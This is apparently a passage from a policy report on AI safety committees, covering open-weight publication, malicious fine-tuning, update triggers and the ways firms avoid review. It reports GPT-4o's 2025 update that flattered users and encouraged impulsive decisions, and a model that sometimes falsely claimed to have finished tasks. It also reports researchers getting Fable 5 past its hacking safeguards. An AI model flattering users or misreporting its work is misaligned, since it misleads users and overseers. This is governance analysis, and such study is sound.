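One of the strongest arguments for publishing weights is that it lets outsiders scrutinize the models. Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 models because the developers had published the weights, and some research into how models work internally needs the same access. Open models also let a hospital keep patient data on its own computers and let companies avoid depending on a supplier that may change or withdraw a model.

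Open models can also be cheaper. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that got about as far. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese open models would hurt British firms that can't afford the largest American labs' fees. Tse and colleagues add that openness gives people outside a few rich companies and countries a say in how AI develops.

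A developer could preserve some of the scrutiny by giving vetted researchers access to the weights, but it would choose who examines its model. Vetted access also wouldn't help hospitals or small firms. A committee told to consider only safety might ignore these losses, so a statute could require it to weigh them in its written reasons.

Developers may also argue that a refusal achieves little because comparable models are already available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated on December 3 that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. A closed model had first reached K3.1 Pro's score on a combined index of benchmarks 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

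Three months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag in the abilities that matter most to a committee. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index. UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten in 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for.

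A closed model is also a poor substitute for an open one for criminals, because the developer can monitor it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, a developer could publish a model with any ability that a closed model already has. OpenAI more usefully asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of *open* models. On most tests, it found another open model that scored at or near the same level. Even this comparison can allow a large increase in danger over time if each developer publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last.

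The committee should also ask who would lack a substitute for the model if its weights were withheld. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives an example in which defenders would find alternatives faster than attackers, so publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. The numbers are illustrative, and publication could help the defender more if, for example, a small charity were defending itself against a state with its own models.

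Finally, a veto over publication could favour closed firms, which would never need this approval. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs worry that safety frameworks will entrench the dominant companies. An American law might also hold back Ergo's successors while leaving Kimi untouched. These objections are serious against a ban but weaker against a review limited to covered models, since a developer that can afford more than 10^26 training operations can afford to test the result. A committee could still block publication to protect API revenue, so the law should forbid it from considering the company's profits.

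### Judging the worst plausible version

When a model's weights are published, the committee has to judge the worst version that somebody could plausibly make from them, whereas for an API launch it can judge the model together with its filters, monitoring and account rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment must cover malicious fine-tuning.

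In OpenAI's review of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained one version of the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges in a coding environment. They then compared both with existing open and closed models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached the "High" capability level in the company's risk framework. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

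*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so the margin between the two models may have been thin.

The committee must decide who might plausibly modify the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with the resources of an AI developer. Since any of them can repost a modified version, the committee should usually plan for the most capable group with a reason to try. Tse and colleagues also recommend setting the danger threshold lower for open models than for hosted ones.

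The committee can't test tools that don't exist yet, but it can leave a margin for them. Suppose it considers a model too dangerous once it completes 50% of a set of simulated attacks. The worst modified version completes 30% today, and better tools add 10 points a year. The published model would reach 50% in two years, and no one could withdraw it. The committee could approve a hosted model now and review it next year, but for publication it has to decide now whether defenders will be ready in two years.

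### How the law treats open models

In 2024, a US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but recommended building the capacity to monitor them, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The voluntary August framework that followed Executive Order 14409 defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, and nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Officials told companies that they might later extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

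The framework relies on cooperation before release, which Chinese labs were unlikely to offer. This may explain why it excludes Chinese open models, but not why it excludes American ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. It is also unclear how the framework treats a model that is first offered through an API and later released with open weights. The model might be covered at first, but the developer could apparently publish the weights without another review.

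The EU's AI Act treats the most powerful models in nearly the opposite way. It exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. But the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The exemption also requires a free and open-source licence, so Kimi K3's commercial terms might disqualify it regardless of systemic risk.

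Neither system requires a developer to get approval before publishing model weights. The American state laws have no general exception for open models, but they might not require a new report when a developer publishes the weights of a model that customers already use.

### API launch in March, weights in September

Suppose a committee approves a model for an API launch on March 1, when it matches the best closed models. The committee relies on filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks and on staff who close suspicious accounts. In July, management asks to publish the weights on September 1. The table shows when a comparable open model would appear under each estimate of the gap.

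| Estimated gap | Comparable open model appears | Position on September 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: 93 days | June 2 | Available for three months |
| Epoch AI: four months | July 1 | Available for two months |
| UK AISI, cyber only: four to seven months | July 1 to October 1 | Possibly available |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks: eight to ten months | November 1 to January 1 | Not yet available |

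The six-month wait makes publication safer under the first two estimates, but still leaves open models behind under the last one. The committee should therefore compare the model with actual open models in each dangerous field instead of relying on a general average.

The committee also has six months of API records. If the filters blocked 2,000 requests a month for help with serious attacks, the committee knows that some users want such help and that the filters will no longer stop them. It should ask for new tests on modified versions of the model, using September's tools. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the mode of release changes, even if the model hasn't.

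The developer may have updated the model several times since March and may still hold an earlier version without safety training. The committee should approve one exact file, identified by a digital fingerprint, so that management can't publish a different version by mistake or on purpose.

Moonshot left much less time to test Kimi K3, which launched on July 16 with its weights due by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This was useful evidence, but the testers could run only some of their cyber tests and reported none on fine-tuned versions. A law could require at least 60 days between a request to publish weights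 and the committee's vote, and forbid the developer from announcing a release date before the vote.

If the committee refuses publication in September, customers keep their API access, so a refusal is less disruptive than shutting down a preview. A mistaken refusal delays the benefits of openness, but published weights cannot be recalled, so the committee has reason to wait when the evidence is closely balanced. The same reasoning could justify waiting forever, so the committee should have to reconsider a refusal after perhaps six months, when comparable open models may have arrived.

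## Fine-tuned variants and incremental updates

A safety committee approves one particular version of a model. Six months later, the developer may have retrained the model several times, connected it to new tools and let customers fine-tune copies. The definition of a release event has to specify which of these changes require the committee to review the model again.

There is no good technical answer to whether a changed model is a new model. On a strict view every update is, since altering one parameter out of a trillion produces a different file, while on a loose view no update ever is. The European Commission (2025) takes roughly the loose view in its guidelines on general-purpose models, because techniques such as distillation and merging (combining the weights of several models) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle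 to start with the large pre-training run, in which the model learns its general abilities, and to include everything the developer does to it afterwards.

This works for the Commission because a developer can owe a fresh check even when its model isn't new. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must assess that risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". A safety committee could likewise separate the question of whether a model is new from the question of whether it needs a fresh check. The committee needs to know whether its earlier approval still holds, so it should compare each changed model with the reviewed baseline, meaning the last version it approved.

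### Who makes the change

Many of the derived models a committee sees will come from the original model's developer. The developer knows what it changed and can test both versions side by side, so a law can reasonably require approval before the new version replaces the old one.

Customers can also fine-tune a hosted model through the developer's service. The customer supplies the examples and the developer's computers do the training, so it isn't obvious which of them made the customised model. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. That factor usually favours treating the developer as the maker, because the developer stores the customised weights and can delete them.

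If 5,000 customers each fine-tune two models a month, the committee can't review all 10,000. It could instead approve the fine-tuning service, including which models customers may fine-tune, what the developer screens out of the training data, and which automated tests a customised model must pass before the customer can use it. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so even honest customers' models need testing.

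The original developer's committee has its chance to consider how outsiders might change an open-weight model when it votes on publishing the weights. But some of those outsiders are large companies that build products on downloaded models, and a law could require them to have their own committees.

The state laws apply only to a model's developer. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a company that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune somebody else's model seems to fall outside the definition of a developer, however dangerous the result, because its own computing is far below the 10^26 threshold.

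When a developer updates its own model, the computation used counts towards that threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, but it becomes one if an update uses another 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. A committee with the same threshold would first review this model as an update, with no reviewed baseline to compare it with.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

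A developer can change what a model does without retraining it. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update that had changed Grok's instructions but not the underlying language model.

Instructions can also make a model safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when its system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation, included safety instructions. Deleting those instructions would undo part of the improvement, and the deletion would not appear in a log of training runs.

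Extra computing power at the time of use can matter as much as extra training, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of attempts. If the developer lets it try 100 times and a program checks each result, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The chance would be lower if the model tends to fail in the same way each time.

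A model that only answers questions poses new risks when its developer gives it a web browser, and further risks when it can use the browser to submit forms and make payments. Developers also adjust the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block certain requests.

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter on severe risks in the EU's code of practice, treats variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model. A company assessing systemic risk must generally consider its most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use.

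### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, validated doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

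OpenAI published a fairly candid explanation in early May. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and decided to release the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

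A rule that left small updates to the developer would therefore have failed here, even with an honest developer. But a committee might not have stopped the update either. Directors who saw only the test scores and the trial results would probably have approved it. They would have needed to hear about the testers' unease, which was the best warning available.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic launched two products built on a single model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as requests that appear meant to copy the model by distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing without the hacking safeguards. It also planned a third configuration for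 selected biologists, which would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking ones.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they don't differ in training. They are also hard to tell apart in ordinary use. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Almost all the difference in danger comes from a small share of requests. In Anthropic's hacking tests, which didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, whereas Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model.

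A committee should approve a configuration, meaning the weights together with the safeguards and the permitted recipients. If it approved "the model" based on Fable 5's test results, management could later switch off the classifiers and argue that nothing new had happened. It is debatable whether Mythos 5 is a "substantially modified version" of Fable 5 under California's law. The answer mattered little because Anthropic launched both on the same day, but it would matter a great deal if a developer launched the restricted version in June and lifted the safeguards in September.

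The approval should also list the safeguards individually, because a product's name doesn't identify them. The system card for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another, though it makes clear which configuration each test used.

Developers should be able to tighten safeguards immediately and tell the committee afterwards, needing approval only to loosen them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the events behind the export controls that took Fable 5 offline that June. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. If every change to a safeguard needed approval, a fix like this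 would be delayed while the weakness could still be exploited.

Some updates both loosen and tighten safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic also gave it a wide safety margin, so its classifiers still block some harmless requests. The simplest rule is to treat an update as a loosening if it unblocks any category of request that the reviewed baseline blocked.

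### Measuring the change by training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide when a modified model counts as new. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't know or estimate the original's training compute, and the original posed systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

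California's vetoed SB 1047 set fixed thresholds for fine-tuning. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The table compares the limits for two sizes of original model.

| Rule | Original trained with 10^26 operations | Original trained with 10^27 operations |
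|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | About 3.3 × 10^25 | About 3.3 × 10^26 |
| EU, original compute unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million | 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million |

For the larger model, a company that knows how much compute the original training used can do 100 times as much further training before crossing the European limit as a company that doesn't. Developers who keep their training figures secret therefore make the rule stricter for everyone who builds on their models.

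All of these limits are far above ordinary fine-tuning. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so modifying a model with a third of its original compute means using about a third as much data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion, or 50,000 times as much as a company would use if it fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, and its *General FAQ* says those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

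A compute test would almost certainly have missed the GPT-4o update, and the step from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would count as zero. The test can also flag an update that doesn't make a model noticeably more dangerous, such as one where a developer spends 40% of the original compute teaching it to write well in thirty more languages.

Both rules were meant to allocate responsibility for modified models, not to decide when a developer should check its own updates. The European threshold determines when somebody else takes on a provider's duties, which cover only the modification. It doesn't apply to the original developer, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out. Under SB 1047, by thezvi's reading, the original developer stayed responsible for a version whose fine-tuning fell below the threshold.

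For that purpose, compute has an advantage because a company can work out before it starts whether it will exceed the threshold. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a business that lightly fine-tunes a model for a customer-service chatbot and takes on no duties as a model provider. CMS advises such businesses to record why their changes fall below the threshold. A safety committee could ask for the same record whenever management decides that an update doesn't need approval.

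Distillation needs its own rule, because a distilled model can have much of a larger model's ability without repeating its training. Under New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its developer spent more than $5 million on compute. For other models, the cost had to exceed $100 million. California counts the operations used to modify "a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether that includes the original model's training when the distilled model is a separate model.

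The New York clause was a sensible fix, but it would not cover a distilled model that cost $4 million to produce, and $4 million buys more computing every year. The act also defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could argue that its model's capabilities fall short of that definition.

### Measuring capability and behaviour

Testing the changed model is more direct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since revised, required a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met this test if its improvement in dangerous fields was equivalent to four times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second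 condition because it had no good way to measure the combined effect of many small improvements.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that runs light, possibly automated tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or new teams of users. The developer repeats the full risk assessment when the model's capabilities, behaviour or configuration change materially. METR wrote the framework mainly to illustrate the EU's code and doesn't present it as a recommendation, but this division would suit a committee, which could leave the light tests to staff and see only the results that exceed a set threshold.

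A test of dangerous capability would not have flagged the GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering, because flattery doesn't require a more capable model. The same kind of test would give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very different scores if testers ran it with the safeguards on, but the same score if they turned the safeguards off.

A behaviour test measures how the model acts rather than what it could do. A statute might require review if the rate of harmful answers on any listed test rises more than two percentage points above the reviewed baseline. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. A rule based on behaviour tests only detects problems that somebody has thought to test for. OpenAI could have had such a rule in April 2025 and still launched the GPT-4o update, because flattery was not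 among the listed tests.

Behaviours also rarely all improve or all worsen together. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. An average of these results might show almost no change, so the limits should apply to each behaviour separately. Some tests will then need repeating, because with fifty tests one or two will cross a limit by chance.

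### New tools and the developer's own criteria

METR's example framework requires tests "before granting the model new tools and other abilities". A committee could turn this into a trigger by requiring sign-off whenever a model can reach a system or take an action that the reviewed baseline could not. This trigger would be as easy to apply to variants and updates as to internal use. However, it would miss an update that made a model more flattering or much better at using the tools it already had. It would also require sign-off for adding a calculator, unless the law exempted harmless tools by name.

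The remaining approach lets the developer decide, as California does by leaving large developers to interpret "substantially modified" in their published frameworks. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report on a modified model but don't have to explain their criteria.

Even a large developer can change its criteria and then has 30 days to publish and justify the change. It could therefore loosen its definition, ship an update and publish the new definition later. National Law Review notes that a state department must review some of the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, so the law could improve on this point.

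Developers know their models best, and written criteria can keep up with the technology better than a statute can. Anthropic has backed updating the published information when a developer substantially modifies a model. Letting developers write the criteria is a reasonable compromise for a disclosure rule, but for a veto, the committee should write them rather than management. OpenAI's expectation of a "subtle" update illustrates why.

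The table shows how each test applies to four changes a developer makes to its own model, assuming a drafter has extended the one-third rule to developers.

| Test | GPT-4o update | Lifting Fable 5's hacking safeguards | Giving a chatbot a browser | Heavy retraining in thirty languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of training compute | Almost certainly no review | No review | No review | Review |
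| Dangerous capability | No review | Review if testers leave the safeguards on | Review if the test uses the browser | Probably no review |
| Behaviour | Review only with a test for flattery | Review | Probably no review | Probably no review |
| New tools or permissions | No review | Review only if the rule counts safeguards | Review | No review |
| Developer's own criteria | Probably no review | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |

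No single test sends all three of the riskier changes to the committee. A trigger that combined capability, behaviour and permissions, and counted a lifted safeguard as a new permission, would come close. The GPT-4o update would still reach the committee only if someone had a test for flattery.

### When the EU's code requires an updated report

The EU's code of practice combines several of these tests. A company that signs it must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for calling the risks acceptable. The code gives five examples:

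- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance as ending the justification has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, behaviour or means of acting have changed materially, or will, for instance through more post-training, extra tools or more computing power at the time of use.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
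- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong.

The last three can apply even when the model hasn't changed. In a similar case in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. A committee that reviewed only changed models would not have reconsidered the ones already in use.

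The timing rules are stricter than those in any of the American state laws. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model qualifies as at least as safe as one the company has already assessed.

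A drafter could turn much of this into a sign-off rule by adding a vote, but would need to address two gaps. First, as Kwon and Casper point out, the company itself decides which changes are "material". Second, the company must finish the assessment beforehand only for changes that reach the market, so it could update a model that its own engineers use and write the assessment later.

The first example on the list is probably the most useful to a committee. When the committee approves a model, it could state which changes would end the approval, such as gaining access to payment systems or scoring above a certain level on a biology test. Management would then have much less room to argue about whether a change is material.

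### Ten updates of 3%

Suppose the law requires review when an update raises a model's risk score by 10% or more. The developer ships ten updates, each of which raises the score by 3%. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, no update triggers a review. But 1.03^10 is about 1.34, so the tenth version scores about 34% higher than the one the committee approved. A developer that improves its model every month will produce the same pattern without deliberately splitting up the changes.

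Measuring from the reviewed baseline fixes the problem. The table shows the case where the committee approves each version it reviews and that version becomes the new baseline.

| Update | Risk score (original = 100) | Rise over previous version | Rise over reviewed baseline | Review needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 109.3 | 3% | 9.3% | No |
| 4 | 112.6 | 3% | 12.6% | Yes |
| 7 | 123.0 | 3% | 9.3% | No |
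| 8 | 126.7 | 3% | 12.6% | Yes |
| 10 | 134.4 | 3% | 6.1% | No |

The committee reviews two updates out of ten, which seems a manageable workload. The score still reaches 134, but the committee has approved most of the increase. Since the committee could keep approving modest increases indefinitely, the law should either add a fixed ceiling on the score or require the committee to compare the model with the original at every second or third review.

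Comparing each new version with the baseline also works better when tests are imprecise. If repeated runs of a test vary by 4%, a 3% rise can't be distinguished from chance. Ten successive updates could each raise the score by 3% without any single comparison detecting it, but the combined rise of 34% would be obvious against the baseline. The developer has to keep the baseline version and retest it alongside the new one, because testers get better at drawing out what a model can do and the old score may be too low.

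A model made by merging fine-tuned variants should also be compared with the last model the committee reviewed. If a coding variant and a chemistry variant each score 8% above that baseline and the developer merges them, the merged model might score only 7% above either parent but 15% or more above anything the committee has seen.

### Change rules for reactors and medical devices

Other regulators have dealt with incremental change for decades. In the United States, the operator of a nuclear plant can alter the plant without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval if the change passes the tests in a regulation called 10 CFR 50.59. The operator must ask for a licence amendment if, among other things, the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, make a new type of accident possible, or depart from the calculation method behind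 the original safety analysis. The operator applies the tests itself, keeps a written evaluation and reports its changes at least every two years.

The regulation covers new kinds of accident as well as larger risks, and a safety committee's trigger should too. A score on existing tests wouldn't have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, but asking "could this change cause a problem that we have never assessed?" might have.

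Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, 377 more than the old ones, and used a different alloy and different internal supports. Edison obtained amendments for some related licence terms but concluded under 50.59 that the generators themselves didn't need a licence amendment. In January 2012, less than a year after one of the reactors had restarted, a tube leaked. Inspectors found that tubes had been vibrating against each other and wearing thin. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison retired both in 2013.

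Critics blamed the decision to treat the generators as near-identical replacements. The Commission's inspector general later found that its inspectors had missed shortcomings in Edison's evaluation in 2009. This is good evidence that a company can convince itself that a large change is small, and that a regulator who checks the paperwork may miss the mistake. It is weaker evidence that prior approval would have prevented the leak, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam, and reviewers might have relied on the same figures.

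The nuclear rule also has a moving baseline. Operators compare each change with the current safety analysis, which includes earlier changes they approved themselves. Under industry guidance that the Commission endorsed, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident generally counts as minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the remaining gap below the regulatory limit. An operator could make ten changes that each use the full 10% and stay below the limit, but only about 35% of the original gap (0.9^10) would remain, all without seeking outside approval.

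The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this better for medical devices. The maker of a cleared device must apply again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". FDA guidance from 2017 tells makers to use the most recently cleared version as the reviewed baseline for comparison, not the version currently on sale. Small changes therefore add up until they require a new application.

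A weakness of medical device clearance is that every clearance creates a new baseline. Companies can win clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. One version of DePuy's ASR hip implant reached the American market through a long chain of such comparisons. DePuy recalled its ASR implants in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery.

Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI-based device describes the updates it intends to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those updates without a new application. To guard against drift, Congress allowed only the version from before the planned changes to serve as the comparison for a later device.

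A safety committee could approve a similar plan for a language model. The plan might allow monthly updates that correct errors or adjust tone, as long as every dangerous capability and listed behaviour stays within a set distance of the reviewed baseline. Any other change, such as a new tool, a lifted safeguard or a new training signal, would go to the committee. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings might have qualified as a new signal. The plan could also let any expert tester who thinks a model is "off" send the update to the committee, even when every score is within its limit.

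## How narrow definitions let firms avoid review

A safety committee can review only what the trigger describes, so a developer may try to avoid review by getting the same result another way. If review burdens developers, they choose what to call their actions and in what order to take them, and outsiders can't easily check, then activity should shift to whatever the trigger leaves out. For example, if the committee had authority only over a "public launch," developers would hold fewer public launches and release more previews.

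### Does avoidance pay?

Review costs developers money mainly by delaying release. If a review takes three weeks and each week costs the developer $5 million in sales, skipping it saves $15 million. If the fine were $1 million, the most that the state laws on frontier AI allow for a first violation, skipping would pay even if the state were certain to find out. If the state caught only one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to deter the developer.

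The calculation leaves out reputation, court orders and the possibility that managers want the review. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra although no statute required it to. The result also depends on the review being slow. At the same rate, a two-day review would cost about $1.4 million, which is hardly worth risking a scandal to avoid. Firms therefore have the most reason to avoid long reviews that could end in a refusal, and a legislature would probably want such reviews for the most dangerous models.

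Developers control their labels, but some labels cost them money. A bank may refuse to build on a product marked "experimental", and a company that has told a regulator its model is unremarkable will still want to advertise it to customers as exceptional, which can be used as evidence against the company. The order and size of the release steps are easier to manipulate. If the trigger is "more than 100 outside users", a developer can stay below it by opening four previews of 80 people each, without putting off customers.

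Anyone can try a public product and judge whether its label fits, but outsiders have a much harder time discovering a hidden test or an internal model.

Even if the premises are true, developers might only use gaps they happen to find, without changing their plans. There is little data on this for AI, but there is some from merger law. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the US government of large mergers and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. In 2001 the basic deal-size threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while the number of such deals between competitors rose sharply.

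Those companies did more of what no longer needed notification, without disguising anything. This is good evidence that companies change their behaviour depending on where the law draws the line. The evidence may not fully apply to AI, since a developer racing its competitors would probably launch most of the same models under any rule and change only the form of the launch.

### Five routes around a trigger

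| Route | What the developer does | Wording that allows it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Calls a launch a preview or an experiment, or says the model is not a frontier model | "Release", "general availability", "frontier model" | Apply the trigger to the substance |
| Splitting | Divides a launch or a change into steps that are each too small to count | Any limit on size or number | Add related steps together |
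| Using a partner or affiliate | Lets another company offer the model | A duty that covers only the developer's own acts | Attribute the other company's acts to the developer |
| Staying internal | Uses the model heavily without offering it to anyone | "Third party", "the public" | List internal use in the trigger |
| Asserting an exemption | Tells staff that the model needs no review | Any trigger that management interprets | Require written reasons |

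A developer can avoid review in most of these ways without lying. If a rule covers only releases to third parties, a developer can lawfully keep a model internal and lose only the revenue from selling access. A company that mainly wants the model for its own AI research may not mind losing that revenue much.

Several routes around review also look like good practice. A developer may start with a few users and add more in stages either out of caution or to stay below a limit. Claude Mythos Preview would have escaped a public-launch trigger because its developer was cautious. A drafter who tries to close these routes by punishing bad motives will therefore miss some of the most important cases.

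### The Deployment Safety Board

The best-documented failures to follow a review process involve the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and its then-largest investor, Microsoft, set up to review AI systems before release. The board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors and predated its current safety committee. Three episodes from 2022 and 2023 are known, mostly from journalists' interviews and leaked documents. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since added some sworn testimony.

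In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through Bing without telling users which model they were talking to. According to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the test bypassed the joint board, and Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test but later confirmed it.

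OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a *New Yorker* passage in which an employee stopped Tasha McCauley, a director, as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

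Microsoft's test shows how a partner's actions can fall outside a rule written for developers. If OpenAI did advise against the test, it wasn't using Microsoft to get around its own process. But a law that said only "a developer shall not release a model without sign-off" might not have covered the test, because on a literal reading OpenAI, the developer, had released nothing.

One witness in Musk's lawsuit thought the India test itself posed little risk. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, argues instead that text from the test entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. That is hard to verify, and Bing's public launch in February 2023 probably produced far more such text. The witness's view seems better supported, but it concerns only one test, and the joint board was meant to judge the risk before anybody used the model.

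The second episode concerns features of GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. The trial accounts cited here include no testimony about this, and it is unclear from the summary whether the other two reached users without approval or were still waiting for it.

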